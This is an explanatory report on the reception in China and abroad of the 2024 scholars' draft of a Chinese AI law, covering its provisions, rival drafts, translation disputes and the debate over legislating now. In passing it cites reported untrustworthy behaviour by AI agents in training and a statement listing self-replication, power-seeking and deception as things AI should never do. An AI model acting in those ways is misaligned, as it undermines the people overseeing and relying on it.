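# How the 2024 Scholars' Draft of a Chinese AI Law Was Received in China and Abroad

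## What the scholars' draft is and what it proposes

On 16 March 2024, seven Chinese experts published a 96-article proposal for a national law on artificial intelligence. Its formal title is the "Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)", or the scholars' draft for short. They wrote it as a suggestion to legislators. It has no legal force, and the government never issued it as its own draft.

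China regulates AI through separate rules for particular technologies. By August 2023, regulators had issued rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters images, sound and video, including deepfakes) and generative AI such as chatbots. A comprehensive AI law would be a single national statute covering AI in general. As of 2026, no official draft of such a law had appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers.

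### Why scholars were writing an AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues an annual legislative work plan listing the laws it intends to work on. The plan released on 6 June 2023 included an AI law, as Caixin Global's *China puts drafting AI law on national legislative agenda* (2023) reported.

The State Council included an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan without publicly assigning any ministry to draft it. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills meant for the legislature that year, each with a named drafter. The Ministry of Education, for instance, was drafting the bill on preschool education. The annex also lists 34 bills that the State Council was only preparing to submit, and it names no drafter for any of them. The AI law is in this second group, between a broadcasting law and a pharmacists' law.

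Chinese academics often step in at this stage. They usually offer two or three versions of an important law before it passes, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. Little of their work may survive in the final law, even when they are working at the government's request. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a 2023 forum of short commentaries, gave the example of the Personal Information Protection Law. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on the subject, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials revived it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

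Scholars also have no right to put a bill before the legislature. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only certain state bodies (the State Council, the Supreme People's Court and a few others) or a group of at least ten Standing Committee members can submit a bill to the committee, which passes most laws. The committee then normally discusses the bill at three meetings before voting. Experts are formally heard during that stage, at meetings on a bill already on the agenda. Until then, a scholars' proposal can influence the law only if someone with the power to draft or submit a bill borrows from it.

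People read scholars' drafts because they can influence official rules. Matt Sheehan, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that China's existing AI rules grew out of a back-and-forth among many actors, rather than coming down as edicts from Communist Party leaders.

### The drafters and their official ties

The drafting group had seven members:

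- Zhang Linghan, professor at China University of Political Science and Law, who led the work
- Yang Jianjun, professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Zhao Jingwu, associate professor at Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, associate professor at East China University of Political Science and Law
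- Zheng Zhifeng, professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, associate professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

They presented the text at a conference in Beijing, and an institute at Han's university posted it on WeChat the same day. Zhang was already well known outside China as one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Global Times reported that all seven had taken part in legislative work before.

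*Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a notice from the US law firm Akin, mistakenly credits the draft to "seven law schools". One of the institutions behind it, CAICT, is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the ministry co-signs the AI regulations of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and does much of the technical work that supports them, often through CAICT and similar bodies. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that a working group Zhang co-chairs held a seminar with a CAICT research office in January 2024 on the risks of highly general AI, where the speakers also discussed the making of China's AI law.

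None of this amounts to official backing. One engineer's place in a drafting group does not commit the institute, let alone the ministry above it, to the draft, and the work plan had given that ministry no mandate to write an AI law. But the CAICT connection makes it likely that the drafters knew regulators' concerns and that officials would see the draft.

### Support for the industry

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has nine chapters. A long chapter on promoting the industry (Articles 14 to 31) follows the general principles and comes before the detailed duties on companies.

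Much of that chapter concerns computing power and data. The state would plan the country's computing infrastructure, run public computing platforms and make sure that small and medium-sized firms could use them. Provincial governments would open more public data and build pools of it for AI. Other articles offer tax credits, encourage insurance for AI products, give safe and reliable AI priority in government purchasing, and provide for teaching the public digital skills. Most of these provisions are worded as encouragement and set no sums or deadlines. Article 16 is firmer, allowing authorities at provincial level or above to hand a computing facility to another operator if the current one can no longer run it or if serious risks arise there.

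Article 24 deals with copyright, and for AI developers it is probably the most valuable clause in the chapter. A developer could train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission and without payment if three conditions hold:

1. the use differs from the data's original purpose or function;
2. it does not affect the normal use of the data;
3. it does not unreasonably harm the legitimate rights and interests of the data's owner.

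The developer would still have to mark the source of the data conspicuously. This is easy enough for a model trained on a few licensed archives, but it is hard to see what compliance would look like for one trained on billions of web pages. The article does not specify where the marking should go or how specific it must be.

### Critical AI and general-purpose AI

All developers and providers would have to assess security risks before offering a product, and keep the records for at least three years. Heavier duties (Articles 50 to 57) would apply only to "critical AI". This class covers systems that run in critical information infrastructure, systems that have a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which other products can be built) that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Other laws or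 administrative regulations could add further systems.

The third route sets no numerical threshold. Its criteria are vague, as AI Safety in China said, and a company could not tell from Article 50 whether its own model met them. Regulators would decide and, under Article 62, announce the results.

Once a system is on the list, its developers and providers must have a dedicated security unit, a named person in charge whose contact details are public, and an emergency plan. They must tell users about security risks they discover and give them workable ways to supervise the system. They must also report mergers and closures.

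Article 77 adds a separate duty for general-purpose AI, which the drafters define by its broad cognitive capabilities and its use in many fields. Developers would have to make these systems safe and trustworthy through "value alignment", the technical work of getting a system's behaviour to match human values and intentions. They would also have to run regular safety assessments, scaled to the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities. The drafters did not specify how often to run the assessments or which tests to use. The two classes can overlap, since a large foundation model could easily meet both definitions.

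### Who would enforce it

Under Article 59, the existing departments of the State Council would each supervise AI within their own field, and local governments would do the same at their level. The drafters did not propose a new agency, but Article 58 would place a national coordinating mechanism over these bodies to guide strategy, risk supervision and the writing of detailed standards. The text does not name the departments or include a rule for deciding which of them leads when a product falls into several fields, as a medical chatbot might.

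The draft sets out two tiers of fines (Article 82). For an ordinary violation, the authority would warn the company, order it to correct the violation and confiscate any illegal income. It would fine the company up to RMB 1 million only if the company refused to make the correction. In serious cases, an authority at provincial level or above could fine the company up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspend its business or have its licence revoked. The managers responsible would also face fines in both tiers and, in serious cases, a temporary ban from senior posts.

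Under Article 85, the provider of an ordinary AI product must compensate people who suffer harm if the provider failed to meet its obligations under the law. A provider of critical AI must do so unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

### An example: one company, one model

Suppose a company offers a closed foundation model, one whose inner workings it keeps to itself and which customers reach only over the internet. Its turnover last year was RMB 2 billion. (Had it released the model as free and open-source AI, Article 95 would have taken the model outside the law.)

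The company assesses the model's security risks and launches it. It needs no permit under the scholars' draft at this point, though other laws might require one. If the authorities later decide that the model has reached the "certain level" in Article 50, they send the company a notice. The company has 7 working days from receiving the notice to register on a national supervision platform. The authority then has 30 working days to put the registration on record or ask for more material. Article 53 does not require the company to suspend the service while it waits, and it does not give the authority power to reject the registration.

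From then on, the company must assess the model's security at least once a year, with its own staff or through an outside firm. It must promptly fix any problems it finds and report to the authority.

Suppose the service leaks a customer's financial details and she loses money. If the model were ordinary AI, her claim would succeed only if the company had failed to meet one of its obligations, which an outsider would struggle to prove about a closed system. Because the model is critical AI, she would presumably still have to show that the service caused her loss, but the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. Its main evidence would be its yearly assessments. A company that had skipped them would have a weak defence in court and would also be in trouble with the regulator.

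If the regulator treats the skipped assessments as serious, the fine is capped at either RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the company's RMB 2 billion turnover, which is RMB 100 million. Article 82 joins the two ceilings with "or" and has no rule on which one prevails, so the maximum fine is either about $7 million or about $14 million at the exchange rate of May 2024. The percentage ceiling is higher than the fixed one only when turnover exceeds RMB 1 billion. Article 83 requires regulators to consider a company's size and turnover when they set a penalty, which may guide the amount but does not settle the maximum.

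### The rival proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

Seven months earlier, in August 2023, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) had published its own proposal, the CASS model law. An English version is available as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The two texts share much, including support for computing power and data and special duties for foundation models. They differ on permission and the regulator.

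The CASS team built its text around a negative list of AI products and services that need a government permit in advance. The permit covers research and development as well as sale, so if the model in the example were on the list, the company would have needed a permit before it began development. To qualify, the company would have to be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. The authority would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. Providers of products and services not on the list would file basic information within 10 working days of launch. The scholars' draft has no such list and no general filing duty. The CASS team has kept the negative list through its revisions, up to *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*.

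The CASS team also wanted a new National AI Office in charge of the whole field. Mingli Shi, who contributed to the same forum as Webster and Zhou, explained the aim with a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water, which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same thing. Shi pointed out that supervision had stayed fragmented even though the Personal Information Protection Law had given the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role. Shi was writing about the CASS text, months before the scholars' draft existed, but the warning applies more strongly to the scholars' draft because it relies on coordination alone.

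The scholars' draft allows higher fines than the CASS text. Both have a fixed ceiling of RMB 50 million, but the CASS text's percentage ceiling is 4%, so the company in the example could be fined up to RMB 80 million under it and RMB 100 million under the scholars' draft. The scholars' draft is more lenient on liability. Under the CASS text, any developer or provider that has breached its duties must prove that it was not at fault to escape liability, while the scholars' draft places that burden only on providers of critical AI.

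Both groups left regulators to decide what goes on the negative list and what counts as "critical AI", so how much the two laws would differ in practice depends on those decisions. A short negative list could leave most companies freer than a broad reading of "critical AI" would.

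## How Chinese legal scholars and policy experts judged the draft

The drafters were the first to judge their text publicly. Four of them spoke to Global Times when they released it in March 2024, three days after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, the European Union's comprehensive AI law. One of the four, Cheng Ying, spent most of the interview on how the draft differed from the Act.

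### The drafters' own case

Zhang Linghan said the draft would help prevent security risks and guide both the industry's growth and future legislation. Zhao Jingwu emphasised its support for the industry and presented public digital education as a way to control risks from the user's side.

Xu Xiaoben told foreign companies that under the draft they could develop and sell AI in China with no duties beyond those in existing foreign-investment law. The draft differs in this from the CASS model law, which sets nationality conditions for permits.

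Cheng made the most detailed argument, comparing the draft with the EU AI Act. The EU Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. It bans some uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in eight areas, requires transparency from a third group and leaves the rest almost unregulated. Cheng said the scholars' draft concentrates on critical AI and keeps that category limited, while the EU had followed a traditional model of strict, comprehensive regulation that was out of step with industry.

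The contrast with the EU is exaggerated. The scholars' draft would require every developer and provider to assess a product's security risks before offering it, even a harmless one. The EU has no comparable requirement for its lowest risk level. The draft is therefore heavier than the EU rules for the maker of a spam filter, though probably lighter for a company whose product falls in one of the EU's eight high-risk areas but does not count as critical AI under the draft.

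Zhang set out the theory behind the draft in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), a Science of Law article on what kind of AI law China needs. She argued that the law has to allow for uncertainty about AI's direction, fit Chinese conditions and serve the country in international competition. She therefore wanted it to promote development, put people at the centre and take the form of "general provisions", with the system completed step by step. Chinese lawyers know this form from the Civil Code, whose first book sets out general rules on which the later books build.

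The scholars' draft fits that description only in part. It leaves much to later rules, including which foundation models count as critical AI, but it also sets registration deadlines and fines and has a chapter on particular applications such as medicine and self-driving cars. It has 96 articles, compared with 74 in the Personal Information Protection Law. The drafters spelled out procedures but left coverage vague, and a company planning a new model would rather have clear rules on coverage.

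### The Beihang symposium

Two months after the launch, *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social-sciences journal, discussed whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. In a note, the editor wrote that the scholars' draft, the CASS model law and similar proposals had helped AI legislation become the mainstream academic view more quickly, but that the legislation's aims, structure and specific rules were still very much in dispute.

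The symposium is weak evidence that anyone besides the drafters approved of the draft. Six of the eight contributors were drafters. A seventh, Zhou Hui, led the CASS model law, and the eighth, the postdoctoral researcher Zhou Ruijue, co-wrote a contribution with Zhao. The symposium is more useful as a record of where the drafters disagreed.

Yang Jianjun argued that the law should name security as a basic aim and that developers of critical AI should plan and build security measures together with the system. He also wanted the law to ban or prevent several uses of AI, including social scoring and detecting people's emotions at work or in education. He recommended close attention to the EU's strict rules on facial recognition in public places, whereas Cheng described the EU as a model to avoid.

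Zhang prioritized development. "Not developing is the greatest insecurity," she wrote, quoting a report of a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders. She described China as a "leading pursuer" in AI and argued that its law should therefore lighten companies' duties and leave them room for mistakes. She proposed that companies that had complied with the rules should receive corresponding exemptions from administrative and criminal liability. If one company builds on another's foundation model, she argued, the company using the model should bear legal responsibility, and the model's maker should owe only an appropriate duty of care.

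Zhao and Zhou Ruijue went further, complaining that legal scholars had made risk prevention their default and neglected innovation, which in their view should be the law's first aim. They thought the risks had become fairly stable, because newer systems such as Sora and Claude had not produced effects far beyond what legislators could imagine. Later events have cast doubt on that judgement. In October 2026, Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* cited recent disclosures of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents in training as a reason why AI urgently needed to be made explainable and predictable.

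Their case for state support is more convincing. They argued that markets can fail to produce innovation, for instance when the first companies to reach a shared resource keep later ones from using it. This is the reasoning behind public computing platforms.

Only Cheng's essay offers evidence from companies. It reports research among them which found that Chinese large models train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, because copyright makes it hard to pool commercial data or the contents of CNKI, the main Chinese academic database. Cheng therefore wanted an exception for training, worded almost the same as Article 24. The essay does not give the number of companies or the method, so it is hard to judge how reliable the finding is, but the finding explains Article 24 better than anything the drafters told the press.

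In the same essay, Cheng described the EU Act quite differently than in the interview two months earlier. Cheng now wrote that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI, and that China should likewise define a limited field for close regulation. Cheng had also told Global Times that the Act did not address the use of data, but Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, noted in the symposium that the Act has explicit rules on data governance and the compliance of training data.

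Zheng argued that legislators should leave unsettled questions, such as property rights in data, to later statutes. Even the Civil Code has gaps, he said, and a law on a technology changing this fast will need many more. He defended the chapter on nine particular applications as general guidance for future sector laws. Cheng was less keen on such detail and would have left road testing for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to sector laws.

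Han Xuzhi wrote that the law should cover developers, providers and users, including those abroad whose activities could affect China's security or the interests of people there. He would exempt pure scientific research, free and open-source release, personal or household use, and military use. He reasoned that people who publish an open-source model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage a part of the industry China needs. The first point is true, but it also worries critics of open release, because a dangerous model cannot easily be recalled. Han did not address that objection. Zhang would presumably answer that whoever misuses the model is liable.

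Zhou Hui, arguing for version 2.0 of the CASS model law, proposed reducing liability for free and open-source developers under certain conditions. He also defended the negative list, writing that unclear standards for classifying risk upset companies' plans and raise their costs, while a list gives them certainty. Zhou did not name the scholars' draft, but his criticism applies to its Article 50, which lacks clear standards. Zhang replied that regulators must be able to revise the classes as technology changes. That is a reason to keep numbers out of the statute, but it does not give companies the certainty Zhou wanted.

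Zhou also repeated the CASS argument for a single AI authority. Cheng accepted part of this argument, reporting that companies were struggling with overlaps between security assessments of models and research ethics reviews. But Cheng advised leaving room in the law for later institutional reform, which postpones the problem.

### Criticism from outside the group

Scholars outside the group often argued about AI legislation in general, so objections that apply to any comprehensive AI law need to be separated from those specific to the scholars' draft.

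*论我国人工智能立法的定位* (*A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China* in its English abstract) is of the first kind. Like the drafters, it strongly supports development, and it criticizes China for treating AI largely as a matter of controlling online content. But it recommends making, amending, repealing and reinterpreting rules across many branches of law in small, quick steps, and warns that a "one-size-fits-all" statute could do damage that legislators would be unable to repair. Chen Jidong expressed a similar worry in the title of *制定即消亡?* ("Enactment, Then Obsolescence?", 2026).

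The drafters' answer was that a law of general provisions with deliberate gaps would be less likely to go out of date, and regulators could adjust the details. This works for the vague parts of the draft but less well for the fixed deadlines and the nine applications.

Copyright is an example of the alternative. The lawyer Zeng Lin, interviewed by Zhong (2026) in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* for the newspaper Procuratorate Daily, pointed out that Chinese copyright law has no clause on training AI models. Zeng expected amendments to that law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases to provide clarity. China could settle the subject of Article 24 this way without an AI law.

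The second kind of objection concerns how a law should sort AI systems. *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, an article on the basic approach to AI legislation, accepts the need for an AI law but rejects risk management as its foundation, because risks are hard to assess and classify and the approach allows some harm. It proposes instead that developers have wide freedom in research, with ethics built into the work, that people affected by AI in use have new legal rights, and that regulators test rules in controlled trials before fixing them. The criticism applies to the scholars' draft because critical AI is a risk class, even though it is the draft's only one. Zhang's dynamic classification would keep that class up to date, but it depends on regulators being able to measure the risk.

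Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, were closer to the drafters' position. In *人工智能立法* (2024) they found existing Chinese rules unclear about their aims and who enforces them, and recommended legislation that combines general and specific parts. They wanted clear minimum safety requirements, partly to keep security concerns from extending to every area and holding back industry. Their main model, however, was the EU Act.

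The drafters face the sharpest opposition over liability. Cheng had argued that service providers have little control over what a model produces, and wanted a "safe harbour" protecting them from liability if they removed unlawful content once notified. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Zhong that this reasoning cannot simply be carried over from the early internet. Developers choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, so in Pan's view they play a substantial part in producing the content. Li Shiliang, a deputy to the National People's Congress, also told Zhong that China needs to hold developers more strictly to account.

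Neither Cheng nor Pan was discussing the scholars' draft, which is tougher on providers of critical AI than Cheng's essay is. But Pan's argument gives a good reason to doubt that it is fair for the draft to leave the burden of proof on people harmed by ordinary AI.

### Whether to legislate now

By 2026 the main dispute was about timing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that two articles in Chinese state media that April opposed a unified law, arguing that conditions were not ripe and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Fudan University scholar Yao Xu made a related case in May for "moving fast in small steps".

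The April articles were not an official decision. In a work plan published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation.

Zhang herself sounded close to the sceptics in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), a China Daily column published on 28 April. She praised China's "small, fast and targeted" rules, from the 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms to the new one on AI companions. She wrote that regulators had stepped in when a concrete problem appeared and had built each rule on the ones before. Good governance, she suggested, might depend "less on a unified grand design" than on responding to risks and refining the tools.

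She went on to describe the approach as a transition towards "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", so she had not given up the goal of an AI law. But she seems to have changed the order, from general provisions that later rules would complete in 2024 to specific rules first and a comprehensive framework last in 2026. The column does not mention her own draft.

In a July interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, made the fullest case for waiting to legislate. He argued that targeted rules already work, and that industries differ so much that a law covering all of them risks containing only empty principles. In his view, court cases and local experiments can provide experience for a later national law, which should come once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules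 perform.

These conditions are sensible, but Zhi offered no test for when China has met them. AI will keep changing, so anyone who wants to delay could claim every year that the conditions have not been met. However, Zhi did want clear rules on training data and liability within three to five years. He also favoured moving algorithm registration and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher level of law when the time is right.

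Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School, answered the same newspaper differently. He wanted legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework covering which social values everyone in the industry must attend to, who decides what, and by which procedures. This is closer to Zhang's general provisions than to Zhi's sector rules. Foreign readers could easily miss the difference, because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combined the two men's answers in English without showing who said what.

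Wang Yi, who works at the same institute as Zhi, made the strongest reply to him in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang argued that scattered rules without a common purpose leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang called for a dedicated AI law with public trust as its central aim because, in Wang's view, the usual attempt to balance efficiency, safety and innovation is unproductive. Zhou Hui, also at the institute, has written a complete model law, so CASS has no single position on the question.

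Both camps can find support in local legislation. Several provinces and cities were drafting AI regulations in 2026, and Zhang told Outlook that they were exploring approaches for national legislation, which is consistent with Zhi's argument for experiments. But experts and local officials in the same report said that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions still need national law, which local experiments cannot replace.

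In October Zhong described an early consensus among academics that China should neither expect to pass one comprehensive law in a single step nor let the technology run unchecked. Zhang and Zhi could both accept that position, which suggests that the consensus settles little.

### Two later drafts with other designs

While some scholars argued for delay, a group led by Chen Kun at Nanjing University released an "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. AI Safety in China noted that it is 13 pages long, while the scholars' draft and the CASS model law are about 30 pages each. Chen had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and AI in the public sector. The Nanjing text is meant to be the basic law, and it leaves the details to other rules.

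The Nanjing group's draft follows Zhang's idea of general provisions more strictly than her own draft does, but it is not necessarily a lighter law. It lists prohibited uses and a broad class of high-risk activities that includes education, employment, finance and healthcare. A recruitment tool would be high-risk under that list. Under the scholars' draft, it would be critical AI only if regulators found that it significantly affected people's freedom or dignity, or if another law added it. The newsletter made this comparison itself and reports no comment by Chen on the scholars' text.

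Zhejiang University's draft, presented on 24 September 2026, was cut from 174 articles to 99, making it about as long as the scholars' draft. What is new is how it classifies AI systems, which Sun Xiaoxia, its leading theorist, explained to Red Star News in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Regulators would grade a system's capacity to act on four levels, the reliability of its judgement on four, and the impact of its task on three. Danger comes from a mismatch between these, such as when a system can act on its own but cannot recognise when something is wrong.

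For software that reads medical scans, for example, the main question under the scholars' draft is whether it counts as critical AI. If it does, the full set of extra duties applies. The Zhejiang group would instead assess a particular version for a particular use, and reassess it when either changed. The same software might be acceptable for routine scans but not for rare diseases, and a system that performed badly could be restricted to simpler work instead of being withdrawn from the market.

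The scheme distinguishes between systems more finely than the critical AI class does, but it is much harder to run. Its three scales have four, four and three levels, which make 48 combinations. Sun acknowledged that his team has not yet worked out how to test the reliability of a system's judgement or how large a gap counts as a mismatch. A regulator could apply the critical AI class sooner, although it is vague.

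Sun does not mention the scholars' draft in the interview or in *中國人工智能立法* (2026), the essay in which he developed the theory. In the essay, he criticised the EU Act for classifying AI by field of use and consequences while neglecting what the system can do. This objection applies only partly to the scholars' draft, because Article 50 also covers foundation models based on their computing power and parameters, though it has no criterion for how reliable a model's judgement is.

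Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the Zhejiang group also took up companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. In the Beihang symposium more than two years earlier, Cheng had reported overlapping reviews and the difficulties of small firms.

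## How the draft was translated and interpreted abroad

Concordia AI analysed the Scholars' Draft in April 2024, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the whole draft into English in May. Few other China-watchers wrote about its contents, and much of the English commentary that seems relevant is about either the CASS model law or Chinese AI regulation in general.

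### The CSET translation

CSET introduced the text by Zhang and colleagues as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that had circulated among legal scholars. This is misleading because no government body had published such a proposal, and the drafters had released their text to the public. The translation does give the full title, including the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", and lists the seven authors and their employers, so a careful reader can work out what the document is. But quoting only CSET's first sentence will make it sound official.

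The law firm Akin Gump distinguished more clearly between the government's draft and academic proposals. Its short notice of 16 April, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), reported that the State Council planned to submit a draft AI law that year and that this draft was not public. It separately described version 2.0 of the CASS model law as the work of legal institutes and universities.

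CSET also wrote that the draft allows the use of copyrighted material for training "in most cases". Article 24 allows it only under three conditions. Only the first is easy to meet, because training a model nearly always serves a different purpose from the one for which a work was created. The other two could cause disputes. For instance, a news archive that sells licences to AI developers could argue that unpaid training interferes with the normal use of its data and harms its interests. "In most cases" is therefore a prediction about how courts would apply the conditions. The prediction may be a good one, but CSET presented it as the content of the draft and left out the duty to mark the source.

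The rest of the introduction covers liability for misuse and the protection of AI-assisted works. It does not mention critical AI, general-purpose AI or the open-source exclusion, so anyone who read only the introduction would think the draft was a law about liability and intellectual property.

### "Safety", "security" and "AGI"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET's translator chose between them case by case and explained this in a footnote. The choice matters because English readers associate "AI safety" with catastrophic risks from advanced systems. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that *anquan* can also refer to the cybersecurity of models or to control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

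In CSET's translation, Article 42 requires a "security risk assessment" before any product launch. The assessment must cover bias, the effects on the public interest and people's rights, ethics review, and whether the protective measures suit the level of risk. Most of this falls outside the ordinary English sense of "security", which suggests protection against hackers.

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, is a second copy of the translation that credits CSET but has different wording in places. CSET's own version uses the same phrase in Articles 42 and 54, but in AGORA's copy, Article 42 requires a "safety risk assessment", while the yearly check on critical AI in Article 54 is still a "security risk assessment". A reader of AGORA's copy could reasonably conclude that ordinary products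 need one kind of test and critical AI another.

Counting how often "safety" appears is therefore a poor way to measure the drafters' concern about advanced AI. Sheehan used a better method, reading the term in context, to interpret a July 2024 Communist Party document that called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Because the phrase came after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, he concluded that it referred to large-scale threats to the public. By the same method, Article 42 of the scholars' draft is mainly about everyday harms. Article 77 is better evidence of concern about advanced systems, because it links *anquan* to value alignment and to a system's capabilities.

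The Chinese term for the systems covered by Article 77 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which in English usually implies a machine that matches human abilities, or "general-purpose AI". A footnote in the CSET translation renders the term as "general AI", because Article 94 requires only broad capabilities, not a resemblance to human cognition. But the translation itself uses "AGI", in brackets in Article 17 and in the heading of Article 77, "Special Requirements for AGI". AGORA reproduces this wording without the footnote.

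"AGI" is better read as Article 94 defines it, since that definition applies to the whole law. A 2024 chatbot that could write code, translate and explain a medical report might well have qualified. If so, its developer would have had to align it and report on its safety as soon as the law took effect. Readers who take "AGI" in its usual sense will think the drafters were writing rules for a human-level machine. They will overestimate how much the drafters worried about the distant future and assume that Article 77 doesn't apply to products already on sale.

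The two English versions also differ by one word in Article 50. CSET's version counts foundation models as critical AI when they reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". AGORA's has "or" in place of "and". If a model must reach all three levels, a very large model still in private testing would not count, because it has hardly any users. If one level is enough, regulators could list it before release. Concordia AI, which quoted the Chinese wording in its analysis, also summarised the criteria with "or", which makes the broader reading more likely.

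### Concordia AI's analysis

In the April 2024 issue of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI judged that the draft favoured development more than the CASS model law did and would place fewer burdens on developers and providers. It pointed out that the draft had no negative list, did not create a new AI agency and excluded free, open-source models.

Concordia AI also found "some concern with frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models. It cited the requirements for registration and yearly testing of critical AI, including large foundation models, and for value alignment and safety reviews of general-purpose AI. It called the thresholds for critical AI vague. It concluded that the scholars' draft and the CASS text together signalled "potential consideration" by the government of safety measures for frontier AI, but that the timeline for an official draft remained unclear.

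The comparison with the CASS text is sound, but the evidence of concern about frontier risks is weak. The same issue of the newsletter reports that leading Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on a statement in Beijing days before the draft came out. The statement lists five things AI should never do: replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive. The scholars' draft sets no specific limit on any of these. Article 77 requires value alignment without naming the values, so a company could comply by training its model to avoid politically unwelcome answers. Companies may also carry out the yearly assessments of critical AI themselves.

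Concordia AI was also close to the people involved. It had translated some of Zhang's earlier writing and was collecting examples of good practice in frontier AI safety with CAICT, where Cheng Ying works. This probably made it better informed than most foreign readers. Because it works on frontier safety, it also had reason to give those few provisions more attention than their place in a 96-article draft would suggest.

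### What DigiChina and Matt Sheehan discussed

DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the set of commentaries to which Webster and Shi contributed, appeared on 23 August 2023, almost seven months before the scholars' draft, and is entirely about the CASS model law. The two texts are easy to confuse because Webster introduced the CASS text as "a scholars' draft of an AI Law", and the editor's note to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of it calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft". AGORA uses almost the same label for Zhang's text, so the date and the lead drafter's name identify each text more reliably than the title.

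In one of the commentaries, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI argued that the CASS team was also concerned about frontier risks. The team wanted a yearly "social responsibility report" on foundation models from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders, and it called for human control of AI even when the AI operates autonomously. The scholars' draft is weaker on both points because it does not require an outside assessor and its articles on human supervision do not mention autonomous operation. The CASS text is therefore better evidence that Chinese legal scholars were worried about losing control of AI.

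Sheehan studies how Chinese rules are made and how scholars contribute to them. His paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2023) predates both proposals. In it, he expected officials to reuse existing tools, such as the registry of algorithms, when they drafted a national AI law.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives an example of scholars' influence. It describes how the Cyberspace Administration published very strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, while large companies such as Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final rules in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

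This gives foreign readers a good reason to take Chinese scholars seriously, but a weaker reason to treat the scholars' draft as a forecast. In 2023 the scholars were correcting a text that officials had already written and wanted to finish, while Zhang's group had no official text to correct. The companies also lobbied in 2023, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the scholars.

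Singer and Sheehan cite an analysis by Zhang for its title, a version of the slogan she quoted in the Beihang symposium, but they do not discuss her draft law. Sheehan came closest to the subject in an interview with Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). Colville noted that the AI law had been "in unofficial draft form since August 2023" and asked whether the leadership was still pursuing it. Sheehan replied that the government seemed to have "pumped the brakes a bit" and that a text was most likely at least two years away. He did not discuss the contents of either proposal, though he had appeared on a panel with Zhang that July. Only his general account of policymaking applies to the scholars' draft.

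### Academic comparisons in English

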